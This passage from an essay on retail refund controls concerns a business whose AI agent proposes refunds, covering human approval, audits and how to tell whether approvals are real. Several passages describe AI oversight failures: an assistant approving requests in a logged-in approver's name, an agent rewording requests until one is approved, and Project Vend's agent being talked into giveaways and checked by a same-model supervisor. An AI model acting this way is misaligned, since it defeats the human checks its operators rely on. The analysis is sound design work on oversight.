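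In many shops, a cashier can refund a small purchase alone, but refunds above a set limit require a manager's code or key. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Cash Register Theft Schemes* (2024) describes a paper version for public bodies. A form records the amount, the employee at the till and the customer. A manager must approve it, or a second person if the manager is handling the return. The form then goes into the drawer and stays with the till's records.

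Manager overrides are meant to stop theft. A cashier who can approve her own returns can record one that never happened and take the cash, and the drawer will still balance. Cashiers can also undercharge their friends, so Broughton, writing on retail security, recommends that the till apply a discount only after a manager enters a confidential code.

In a bank, one employee enters the account and amount for a payment, and a colleague checks them against the original instruction before releasing or rejecting it. The Illinois State Board of Education tells school districts to have one person prepare a payment, another approve it and a third record it in the accounts. Someone who both makes payments and keeps the books could hide a false payment.

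This arrangement is meant to catch errors as well as theft. A clerk who mistypes a digit isn't trying to hide it, so a colleague who reads the original instruction has a good chance of noticing. Requiring two people also stops some thefts, because a thief needs an accomplice, but collusion is harder to prevent.

### How the controls fail

A discount entered with a manager's code shows only that someone knew the code. Ars Technica's *Best Buy worker used manager’s code to get 99% off MacBooks* (2026) reports that police in Florida accuse an employee of using his manager's code to discount 97 purchases for himself and 52 for other people. Best Buy, an electronics chain, lost more than $118,000. According to 9to5Mac's *Store worker allegedly gave himself a 99% discount*, this went on for months, until the manager noticed irregular sales while reviewing inventory. If the allegations are true,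 the approval step did not catch the misuse, and the manager found it through a separate record.

In 2015, auditors in Salt Lake County found that recreation centers were sharing one administrator's user ID and password for their sales system. An approver who lets an AI assistant work in her browser while she is logged in would create a similar problem. The assistant could approve requests in her name, and the log would record the approvals as human decisions. The retailer should therefore require each approval to include something no software agent can supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical key.

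Managers can also misuse their own codes. In a training scenario for auditors, DoD OIG's *Customer Refunds and Incomplete Sales Transactions*, a store manager processed and approved $3,000 of refunds to himself in six months. The store's rules required only a manager's approval, so he could approve his own refunds. Minnesota's rule would have required a second person, but that person might be a cashier whose shifts he sets and who would find it hard to refuse him.

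When a manager shouts the override code from across the shop, two people have taken part in the refund, but only one has looked at the goods or the receipt. *Thefts From The Cash Register*, a training text for store supervisors, warns that employees can alter refund documents when supervisors fail to validate refunds. The US Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG) recommended reminding staff that, under existing policy, refunds must be warranted and managers must review the supporting documents. An approver who reads only the AI agent's case summary is in much the same position as the manager across the shop, because neither has checked the evidence for the refund.

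The checker needs evidence that doesn't come from the person asking for money. *Refund fraud in retail stores* (Challinger, 1996) describes a woman who visited three Australian discount stores ten times in eight weeks and got $2,849 in refunds, without receipts, for computer games and toys. The stores' records showed that none of them had sold any of those games in that period. Even a careful manager would have seen nothing wrong by examining only the games.

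### Customers who look for a weak manager

Challinger worked for Coles Myer, the retail company that owned those stores. In March 1994 the company began to require a valid receipt for refunds, though managers kept some discretion. Detected refund fraud fell markedly, but some fraudsters learned to be loud and aggressive in the hope that staff would give in. Challinger writes that those who found a weak manager went back often. Two nearby stores had roughly equal refund rates before the policy. Afterwards the rate rose greatly at one and fell at the other, and local staff said one of the managers was "an easy touch".

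This evidence comes from only two stores, and Challinger gives no figures for them, but it fits what we would expect when customers can choose who decides. The retailer's customers can't choose their approver, and she doesn't have to face them, so refusing should be easier for her.

A dishonest customer may be able to resubmit a rejected claim. If each approver has an independent 50% chance of catching it, the claim will get through 75% of the time with two attempts and 88% of the time with three. The software should therefore attach the earlier rejection to any new claim on the same order. An agent that keeps rewording a request until somebody approves it creates the same problem, even if the customer asked only once.

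An approver also needs to know that her managers will support a refusal. Challinger mentions the opposite case at J.C. Penney, an American chain that told staff to give refunds with no questions asked. Some loyal employees refused because they could see customers getting refunds on goods they hadn't bought there. They complied once managers explained that the policy gained more in sales than it lost to abuse. If a firm wants its approvers to be lenient, it should tell them so and consider whether it needs approvers.

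### What fraud surveys show

The largest survey of fraud by employees is ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated. They named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

These figures show that people get around controls, but they can't be used to estimate how often controls succeed. Examiners reported only frauds that had happened, and each described the largest one they had investigated, so the figures leave out any fraud that a second signature prevented.

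Nearly half the cases involved collusion. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups get past controls more easily, which is plausible. But large thefts may also need more people, so the gap doesn't measure how well a checker protects against a lone thief.

False refunds and voids at the till appeared in only 62 cases, or 3%, and had a median loss of $14,000, the lowest of any type of theft in the survey. ECR's *Staff Dishonesty in the Retail Sector*, a study of 74 cases, found that 69% of incidents took place at the till but very few at the refund counter, and that the most common method at the till was taking cash. Controls on refunds may be one reason for the low numbers. Either way, replacing cashiers with an AI agent, which would not steal cash, removes only a modest part of a retailer's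 losses.

### Two errors at Citigroup

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after the payment went through, according to *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (Reuters, 2025). The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citi.

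The amount was about 290 billion times too large, so the checker needed no special skill or extra evidence to spot it. The case shows that an official check can miss even an obvious error. It also shows that a firm shouldn't use people for comparisons that software can make, since a simple limit on transfer size would have stopped this payment. The case made the news because it was so unusual, so it doesn't show how often bank checkers fail.

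In August 2020 Citi meant to pay $7.8 million in interest on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan. East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports that some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, and Citi waited two years for an appeals court to rule in its favor. The trial court found that all three people who approved the payment wrongly believed that changing one setting in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank, so adding a fourth approver with the same belief would not have helped.

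### Do two checkers catch more than one?

If two approvers each miss 50% of bad requests, 25% will get past both only if their errors are independent, meaning that a bad request that fools the first approver is no more likely than any other to fool the second.

Two approvers' errors can be linked even if they never speak to each other, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of the bad requests are easy to catch and half are hard, and each approver misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each approver then misses 50% overall. But 1% of the easy requests and 81% of the hard ones get past both approvers, which is 41% of all bad requests.

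| Relation between their errors | Bad requests that both miss | Joint catch rate | Extra bad refunds stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 75% | $210 |
| Half the requests easy, half hard | 41% | 59% | $76 |
| Identical | 50% | 50% | $0 |

The last column is for the retailer's 100 large refunds, which include $840 of bad ones. The second approver has to review the 97 or so requests that the first approves, which costs $194 a day. If she also refuses 2% of the valid ones, the retailer loses another $96 of business. A second check on every large refund would therefore lose the retailer about $80 a day even if the errors were independent, and about $214 if half the bad requests were hard.

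A second approver is worth her cost on refunds above about $580 if her errors are independent of the first approver's. With the mixture of easy and hard requests, that threshold rises to about $1,610, because she will also miss most of the bad requests that reach her.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that errors are linked in practice, even between a person and a model. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the commands it missed. They rejected six. The commands the classifier missed presumably looked harmless to people too.

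Research on double reading, in which two people search the same image, is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the low-prevalence effect, the gap in detection between rare and common targets, and another in which it did not. They add that it may be too expensive for real workplaces even if it works. A second reader could improve overall detection without narrowing that gap, as filming people while they searched did in another experiment that Becker and colleagues mention. Null results for double reading therefore don't prove that a second person is useless, although working with a partner did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulator either.

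Two approvers may also each check less carefully because they expect the other to catch mistakes. If this reduced the share of bad requests each one catches from 50% to 29%, the pair would catch about as many as one approver working alone, even if their errors were independent. The retailer could reduce this risk by not telling the second approver what the first decided, or even whether anyone else has seen the case.

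It could also ask the two approvers different questions. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether one was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people given this task pick something every time. When other researchers added a second step, asking participants whether their pick was really a target, the effect returned.

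The retailer could adapt this by asking an approver to list the five weakest requests she approved that day and having a colleague review those from the original records before payment. The five reviews would cost $10. Suppose the approver let one bad request through each day and her list included it half the time. On average, a tenth of the requests her colleague reviewed would be bad, compared with about one in a hundred if the colleague rechecked everything. The effect might still return when the colleague decides yes or no, but bad requests would be less rare. No one seems to have tested this with refunds.

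### An agent instead of a cashier

The manager's code was originally meant to stop cashiers from stealing, and that reason mostly disappears when an AI agent proposes the refund. Much of the control's value probably came from deterrence. A cashier who knows that her manager will look at each large refund has a reason not to invent one, even if the manager is rather careless. Approval doesn't deter an agent from misreading a returns policy, so the approver has to find the mistake, and the share of mistakes she catches matters more than it did for the manager.

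The retailer's agent also does the work of 50 cashiers who each handle 40 refunds a day. It has no coworker at the next till to correct it when it misapplies a rule, so it can repeat the same mistake many times. Repetition makes the mistake easier for the checker to recognize, because 30 wrong refunds that cite the same clause stand out more than 30 unrelated errors. But she will see the pattern only if enough of the cases reach her, and $30 refunds are never sent to her.

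A customer who learns how to persuade the agent can repeat the trick at any hour and tell others how to do it, whereas persuading a weak manager lets him exploit only one shop.

Replacing the human maker with an agent also makes one type of collusion easier. A dishonest manager used to need a cashier's help, or at least the cashier's silence, to refund a friend's purchase. At the retailer, a dishonest approver needs only a friend who can persuade the agent to propose the refund, and the approver may know from experience which stories the agent accepts. In ACFE's survey, median losses were higher when employees colluded with outsiders, such as customers or suppliers, than when they colluded with other employees.

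Replacing an employee with an agent also removes a potential witness. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds. An agent won't flag an approver who keeps approving claims from the same address unless somebody has programmed it to check. The retailer should at least assign requests to approvers at random and stop them from choosing cases from the queue, so that an approver can't arrange to handle a friend's claim.

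### A model as the checker

A firm could use a second AI model as the checker, which would be cheap and free of fatigue. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small test of this, in which an agent called Claudius, running on Anthropic's Claude models, managed a shop that sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. In the first phase, Anthropic found, staff talked Claudius into giving away numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube, and it did not reliably learn from these mistakes. For the second phase, Anthropic added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

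Cash refused more than 100 of these requests and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89%. That rate alone doesn't show that Cash was too lenient, since a perfect approver at the retailer would approve 98% of requests. But the share of bad requests at the shop was probably far above the retailer's 2%, because many of the shop's customers were employees trying to get something for nothing. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approved requests a careful person would have rejected, so we can't calculate a catch rate.

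After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both meant giving up all the revenue. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's supervision. Cash may not have caused even the fall in discounts, because Claudius also got newer models, better instructions and more tools, and the staff grew tired of asking for deals.

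Challinger noticed something similar among human employees, some of whom readily gave people without receipts vouchers for amounts they would never have given in cash. Pressure to reduce one kind of concession can simply increase another. The retailer should therefore set a combined limit for refunds, credits, discounts and waived fees, and measure all of them by what they cost.

Anthropic blames the disappointing results partly on the fact that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic. Cash canceled the plan after a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States, which neither agent had considered. The two agents also talked to each other freely, sometimes all night, and their conversations drifted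 into "eternal transcendence", whereas a bank would not want its makers and checkers to encourage each other in this way.

The project used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and today's best models are much more capable, so a new supervisor might well refuse more of the bad requests. But if the agent and its checker were still copies of the same model, their errors would still be correlated. A model from another developer that can't chat with the agent should do better, although its errors may still overlap with the agent's because both learned from much of the same text.

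Anthropic had more success with procedure than with supervision. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its price quotes went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The equivalent for refunds would be software that blocks the agent from proposing anything until it has retrieved the customer's original email and the courier's record.

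The shop also showed that an agent can become confused about who its checker is. During a vote on a name for the supervisor, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a colleague's suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that this colleague, Mihir, was the shop's actual CEO, and Anthropic had to step in to restore Cash to the role. A retailer's payment system, rather than its agent, should hold the list of approvers and verify their identities, so that a customer who persuades the agent that he is a manager still can't release the money.

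## Checking a sample afterwards instead of approving beforehand

A firm can let the agent pay refunds at once and audit a sample of them later, rather than have a second approver or AI checker review them before payment. Program Integrity Alliance's *Prioritizing Prevention* (2026), a white paper on fraud against the US government, describes a similar system, often called "pay and chase". The government pays the vast majority of claims first, then relies on audits, lawsuits and exclusions to deal with any fraud it detects.

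An audit can at best recover a bad payment that pre-approval could have stopped. But it doesn't keep customers waiting, and the auditor often has evidence that an approver would have lacked, such as what the warehouse found in the returned box or later claims by the same customer. An auditor can also compare payments made weeks apart and notice a mistake that the agent keeps making.

### What each check is worth

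Pre-approval is worth p × d × L − c per request, as in the threshold calculation. If a firm audits a share s of its payments, the audit is worth

s × (p × a × r × L − k)

per request, where a is the auditor's catch rate, r is the share of the money that the firm recovers and k is the cost of one audit. Both formulas leave out delay, wrongful refusals, deterrence and the value of fixing a fault in the agent.

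Suppose each audit costs the retailer $2, the same as an approval, and the retailer recovers half of the money paid out on the bad refunds its audits catch. The auditor catches 80% of the bad refunds she examines, compared with 50% for the approver, because she can see evidence that emerged after the refund.

| Check | Value per $420 refund | Value per $22 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund beforehand | $2.20 | −$1.78 |
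| Audit every refund afterwards | $1.36 | −$1.82 |
| Audit 5% at random | $0.07 | −$0.09 |

Pre-approval works better for large refunds because the retailer fails to recover half of the money it tries to get back. If it could recover more than 62.5%, auditing every large refund afterwards would be better, even without counting the time customers spend waiting for approval.

For small refunds, neither approving beforehand nor auditing afterwards pays for itself. Auditing a random 5% of the 1,900 daily refunds of up to $200 means 95 audits a day, which cost $190 and recover about $25. The retailer should audit these refunds only if doing so prevents future losses, by exposing faults in the agent or discouraging false claims.

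### Finding a mistake that the agent repeats

Suppose the agent misreads a clause in the returns policy and wrongly refunds n customers. The chance that a random audit includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With a 5% audit, the chance is 64% for a group of 20 bad refunds and 90% for a group of 45.

The auditor also has to recognize the mistake. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, warns that auditors can overlook errors in documents they examine, even if they examine all of them. If the auditor catches 80% of the bad refunds she sees, any given bad refund has a 4% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one falls to 56% for the group of 20 and 84% for the group of 45.

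A repeated fault therefore affects 25 refunds on average (1 ÷ 0.04) before the auditor catches one, which costs $550 at $22 each. The auditor catches half of such faults within 17 refunds, but about one in ten lasts for more than 56.

The agent also keeps making bad payments until somebody reads the audit. If the fault affects 30 refunds a day and the auditor works a week behind, the agent makes another 210, worth $4,620. Working one day behind would save $3,960. Doubling the sampling rate to 10% would save only $275 per fault, so the retailer should clear its audit backlog before it pays for a larger sample.

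A bad refund that looks isolated may have a cause that affects others. PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each error they find, including whether it came from fraud, carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. The retailer's auditor could search every recent refund that cites the same clause to find others with the same error. The approver can't do this for $22 refunds, because she never receives them.

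The best sampling rate balances the cost of audits against the cost of letting faults run longer. Suppose the agent develops 12 faults a year, each affecting $22 refunds, and the auditor never has a backlog.

| Sampling rate | Audits per day | Yearly cost of audits | Average refunds per fault | Yearly loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | $69,350 | 25 | $6,600 | $75,950 |
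| 2% | 38 | $27,740 | 62.5 | $16,500 | $44,240 |
| 1% | 19 | $13,870 | 125 | $33,000 | $46,870 |

On these assumptions, a 5% sample is too large, and 1% to 2% is about right. More frequent faults, or faults in larger refunds, would justify a higher rate. The retailer could start at 5% when it introduces the agent, drop to 2% after several months with few faults, and return to 5% whenever it changes the model or the policy.

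### What a clean sample shows

If an auditor examines n randomly chosen refunds and finds no bad ones, the share of bad refunds is probably low, but it need not be zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the upper limit for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper limit:

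π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean refunds the limit is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same answer.

This assumes a perfect auditor. If she misses a fifth of the bad refunds, the limit rises to about 1.2%. At the retailer's assumed rate of 2%, she would find about five bad refunds among 300, with under a 1% chance of finding none. A clean sample would therefore mean that the agent was doing better than the retailer thought or that the auditor was missing more bad refunds than assumed. Seeded cases can help show which.

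The limit also applies to the number of bad refunds, not their value. Of 300 refunds drawn at random from those up to $200, only about 47 would be above $50. Even if none of those 47 were bad, up to about 6% of all refunds between $50 and $200 could be, with losses of up to $1,760 a day.

*Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018), on audits of claims, argues that the usual formula is wrong for a finished batch. The number of errors in the batch is already fixed, and each refund the auditor clears leaves fewer that could be bad. If the retailer checks 300 refunds from a batch of 600 and finds none bad, the 95% upper limit is 4 bad refunds in the batch, or 0.7%. The difference hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the batch, and the usual formula is still right for estimating how often the agent will make mistakes in future.

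Government auditors often use much smaller samples. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) sets a minimum of 58 items for testing whether transactions follow the law when the controls on them are weak. If all 58 comply, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of transactions do not comply. When the controls seem effective, 80% confidence is enough, which takes 32 items.

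A 5% limit would be too loose for the retailer, because it would allow 95 bad refunds a day among the 1,900, while the retailer assumes 38. But two of GAO's rules are worth copying. If auditors can't examine an item, perhaps because documents are missing, they should generally count it as a failure. Otherwise, an agent that kept poor records would seem to make fewer mistakes. And when a sample in a test of controls fails, auditors shouldn't just add more items and judge the result by the same table, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck.

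When a sample does contain bad refunds, the auditor can use their value to estimate the total for all refunds. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 50 items from 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, which implies $60,000 in total. At the retailer, an auditor checking a 5% sample would find about $51 of bad refunds a day. Dividing that by 5%, and then by the 80% catch rate, gives the full $1,274. An estimate from a single day would be very unreliable because it would be based on one or two bad refunds. After a month at 5%, the auditor would have found about 46, enough to estimate that between roughly 1.4% and 2.6% of refunds are bad.

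### Choosing which refunds to audit

In a simple random sample, every refund has the same chance of selection. This makes estimates easy, but the auditor spends most of their time on $22 refunds. The PCAOB suggests dividing items into similar groups, for example by value, and sampling each group separately.

The retailer can also make a refund's chance of selection proportional to its amount. Election auditors use a similar method. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a check of a local vote in Marin County, where auditors made 14 random draws from batches of ballots, favoring batches that could have distorted the result more. They found no errors, so they could stop without enlarging the sample. An official rolled ten-sided dice to start the random number generator, which made the selection hard to manipulate. The retailer should likewise not let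 the agent or an approver influence which refunds the auditor checks.

If 95 audits a day were weighted by refund amount, about 42 would cover refunds of $50 to $200, compared with 15 in a simple random sample. The auditor would examine about $104 of bad refunds a day instead of $64. However, a fault in $22 refunds would last for 38 refunds on average instead of 25. Amount weighting suits a firm that worries more about costly individual refunds than about small, repeated mistakes by the agent.

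Risk-based selection picks the refunds most likely to be bad. In the earlier example, 30 refunds a day in the middle band go to customers with several recent refunds, and three of these are bad. Auditing all 30 would catch an average of 2.4 bad refunds a day, about five times as many as 30 random audits would. Selecting by risk matters more when failures are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. At the retailer's 2% failure rate, the same chance would require 228 random audits, even if the auditor recognised every bad refund.

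But a firm that audits only risky cases learns nothing about the rest. If the agent starts to make mistakes with ordinary customers, an audit rule that selects repeat claimants will miss them, and a fall in the number of bad refunds the audit finds might look like progress. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tested ways of choosing US tax returns for audit and found that choosing purely by expected yield gave biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding a 10% random sample could cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5.

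*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, gives another reason to look beyond flagged cases. When software flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary reviews raised that to 25. When it flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary reviews still helped because the software could not detect some kinds of error.

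Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, which gives a rule for choosing which AI decisions an expert should check before they take effect. The expert checks every decision with a confidence score below a cutoff and a small random sample of the rest. Each error found in the random sample raises the cutoff, and each error found below the cutoff lowers it slightly. If the expert samples 5% of the decisions above the cutoff and the target is to leave at most 20% of errors unchecked, an error found in the sample moves the cutoff 75 times as far as one found below it, because the sampled error represents many others among the unchecked decisions.

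Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape checking differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors so far and η sets how far each error moves the cutoff. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more checking. If η and γ are both 5%, the gap is at most 40 ÷ n. The retailer's agent proposes about 40 bad refunds a day, so the guarantee is worthless after one day but tightens to 3.3 percentage points after a month. The proof also assumes that the expert is always right, which the retailer's approver certainly isn't.

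### Do audits deter false claims?

The best evidence that audits deter comes from public spending and tax. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2023) studied audits of hospital stays paid for by Medicare, the US health insurance program for elderly and disabled people. Private firms reviewed past claims and took back payments for unnecessary stays. At the audit program's peak, they audited 4% of admissions.

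Shi compared neighboring hospitals that had different audit firms and found that each dollar spent on audits saved the government $24 to $29. Hospitals admitting fewer patients, and so billing for fewer stays, accounted for 89% of the savings, and money that Medicare took back accounted for 11%. Shi found no evidence that the drop in admissions harmed patients. The audits cost hospitals $178 to $218 in administration for every $1,000 saved, much of it apparently for software that checks whether an admission is necessary.

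Tax audits also have effects that outlast the audit. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 randomly selected UK tax returns. In the five years after an audit, audited taxpayers paid additional tax worth 1.5 times what the audits had raised. Only people who had made errors changed their behavior, and the effect faded faster for types of income that vary from year to year. Advani and colleagues conclude that the audits worked mainly by giving the tax authority a record of people's true income, which made later misreporting harder.

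Audits could also backfire by reassuring people who pass them. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, found that UK taxpayers became less compliant after auditors cleared them. Advani and colleagues found no such effect. Their result is more convincing because they used a much larger set of the same random audits and a better comparison group.

A refund audit will probably deter much less than these programs. Hospitals and taxpayers file claims or returns every year and know that audits happen. A shopper may never hear that the retailer audits refunds. Even one who knows has little to fear, because a false $22 claim has only a 4% chance of being discovered. For such claims to lose money on average, being caught would have to cost the customer more than $550. The retailer can ask for the $22 back and close the account, but the customer can open another.

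The tax results suggest that acting on what an audit finds works better than relying on audits to deter false claims. If the auditor finds a false claim, the retailer can record it and send that customer's later requests to an approver, whatever their size.

### When the money is gone

The clearest comparison of the two controls comes from ambulance rides. Medicare pays for ambulances to take kidney patients to dialysis only if they can't travel safely another way, but some companies billed for patients who could. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares lawsuits against such companies with a rule, introduced in some states from December 2014, that required approval before repeated rides.

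Prior approval cut payments by 67.7%. Criminal cases cut payments by 19% in the districts where prosecutors brought them, and civil cases had no significant effect. Eliason and colleagues found no evidence that prior approval harmed patients' health.

Lawsuits worked badly because few companies were sued, and those that were could spend the money or shut down. Eliason and colleagues estimate that a fraudulent company had a 2.4% chance of criminal prosecution. In 27 cases for which they obtained records, the government recovered an average of 51% of what it was owed, but less than 20% in 11 of them. Companies that the government sued had received about $5.4 million each, while the expected financial penalty for fraud was about $72,000.

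This is strong evidence against relying on lawsuits to recover money, but weaker evidence against routine audits, which are cheaper and can cover far more payments. Prior approval also had unusually favorable conditions, because Medicare rejected 65% of requests in the first full year and a single approval could cover many rides. If 65% of the retailer's requests were bad, reviewing refunds of as little as $7 would save more than it cost, even if the approver caught only half of the bad ones.

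The retailer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Once a refund reaches a customer's card, the retailer usually has to ask for the money back, and the customer may ignore the request or have closed her account. An audit also recovers very little of a one-off large loss on average. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds $5,000 once. If the retailer audits 5% of refunds, catches 80% of the errors in that sample and recovers half the money from those it catches, the audit saves an average of $100.

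Asking for money back can also offend honest customers. Suppose the auditor wrongly judges 2% of valid refunds to be bad. Of the 95 refunds she audits each day, she catches about 1.5 bad ones and wrongly accuses about 1.9 customers. If each wrong accusation costs $50 in lost business, the retailer loses $93 a day to recover about $25. It would do better to let customers keep refunds of up to $200 and cancel only unspent credit. Letting the customer keep the money also seems fairer when the agent caused the mistake and the customer told the truth.

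Tax authorities limit costs by conducting many inquiries by letter. According to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), a US correspondence audit costs $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. The retailer's auditor can usually work from the records alone and contact a customer only when a large sum is at stake.

Auditing only paid refunds also misses wrongful refusals. The PCAOB likewise notes that an auditor can't find a company's unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. The retailer should therefore audit some refused requests too, including ones the agent refused without consulting anyone.

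### A combined design for the retailer

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, and sample the rest. For the retailer, this means requiring approval for refunds above $200, or preferably for requests chosen by both amount and risk, and checking a sample of the rest afterwards.

The agent pays refunds below $200 at once, and an auditor checks a random sample of them. A 2% sample means 38 audits a day, which cost $76 and take about two and a half hours. The approver could do them between requests, since she has more than three hours to spare and nobody is waiting for an audit. She wouldn't be checking her own work, because she never approved these refunds. But the audits would add to her daily caseload, and the retailer should move them to someone else if her approvals suffer.

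The third part is an automatic stop when refunds exceed their normal rate. The limit on total refunds described earlier does this crudely, and a separate count for each reason triggers the stop sooner. Suppose the agent normally pays 20 refunds a day for "damaged in transit", and the software stops automatic payments for that reason when the count reaches 35. If refunds arrive independently, a false stop happens on about 0.15% of days. With 20 such counts, a false stop would happen about once a month.

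If a new fault adds 30 bad refunds a day for that reason, the count reaches 35 after about seven hours, by which time the agent has made 21 bad payments. In the earlier example of a misread policy, the overall limit let through about $34,000. If all the wrong refunds had cited one reason, the separate count would have stopped them after about 40 minutes and $3,200.

The stop works poorly against slow faults. If a fault adds only five refunds a day, the count reaches 35 on about 3% of days, so the stop would take about a month to trigger, after roughly 150 bad payments. A 2% random audit would find the same fault after 62 or 63 bad payments on average, and a 5% audit after 25, so the retailer needs a random audit as well as the stop.

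The normal rate should depend on recent deliveries, or the stop will trigger after every big sale. When it triggers, new requests for that reason should go to an approver instead of being refused. She can then read five of the 35 refunds already paid, which takes 20 minutes. If the sudden fault in the example caused the stop, 21 of the 35 are bad. If she catches 80% of the bad refunds she reads, as the auditor does, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one among the five. If she finds none, she can probably let the agent resume paying.

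## How to tell whether approvals are real

The combined design relies on the approver to catch about half of the bad requests above $200. So far the retailer has only assumed that she does, and her approval rate can't confirm it. With p as the share of requests that are bad, d as her catch rate and f as the share of valid requests she refuses,

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

The retailer sees only the result, and very different approvers can produce similar ones. If 2% of requests are bad:

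| Approver | Bad requests caught | Valid requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Rejects one request in 50 at random | 2% | 2% | 98.0% |
| Catches half of bad requests | 50% | 2% | 97.0% |
| Catches few bad requests | 13.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An approver who rejects requests at random can have the same approval rate as a perfect one. An approver who catches only 13.6% of bad requests, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, has an approval rate less than two percentage points from theirs. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people read them.

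Counting rejections over a month is slightly more useful. If 40 of 2,000 large refunds are bad, a perfect approver would reject all 40, and one who catches 13.6% of them would reject about five. But a perfect approver would also reject five if only about 0.3% of requests were bad, and the retailer doesn't know the true share.

### Decision times and activity logs

The case summary takes about 30 seconds to read, so an approver who decides in five seconds can't have read it all. She may be right to decide quickly, for instance if the first line shows that the warehouse has inspected the returned machine. But if she decides most cases in five seconds, she is probably relying on the agent.

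Long decision times prove much less, because a case can stay open on her screen while she does something else. Timing should at least start when she opens the case, since the time from its arrival mostly measures how long it waited in the queue. Averages can also hide fast approvals. If she spends 5 seconds on half of her cases and just under 8 minutes on the rest, her average is still 4 minutes. The retailer should therefore look at the share of decisions that take less than the minimum reading time.

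A log of which documents she opened can be more revealing. If she approved the espresso machine refund without opening the email from day 26, she can't have known that the email was about a coffee grinder. But opening it doesn't prove that she read it, and approvers who learn that managers count opened documents can open every one without reading it.

A run of approvals is suspicious only if it is very long. A perfect approver has about a 2% chance of approving 200 requests in a row, compared with 58% for one who catches 13.6% of bad requests. But if the share of bad requests had fallen to 0.5%, even a perfect approver would have a 37% chance. Of the 400 code reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied, five approved every pull request they reviewed and 52 approved none, but neither record shows how carefully these reviewers read. A manager who notices a long run should review some of the approved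 requests rather than tell the approver to reject more.

### Second opinions and later reversals

When two approvers review the same cases separately, how often they agree is a poor test of scrutiny, because almost any pair will agree most of the time when nearly all requests are valid. Two people who approve everything agree 100% of the time, while two who each catch half of the bad requests and refuse 2% of the valid ones agree about 95% of the time, if their errors are independent. Very high agreement can therefore be a bad sign. The disagreements are more useful, because one of the two must be wrong, and a third person can check the records to find out which.

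Some mistakes surface later, such as when the warehouse opens a returned box and finds a brick instead of the product, or when a customer successfully challenges a refusal. Yu and colleagues suggest showing code reviewers their approval rates alongside the defects that later turned up. Refund approvers could likewise see their approval rates alongside the refunds that turned out to be mistakes.

The bad refunds a retailer discovers after approval are real mistakes on real requests, but the retailer doesn't know how many others it never discovers. Suppose a reviewer approves one bad refund a day and the retailer discovers 30% of them, or about six in 20 working days. If it discovers only three the next month, the reviewer may have improved, the warehouse may have fallen behind, or the drop may just be luck.

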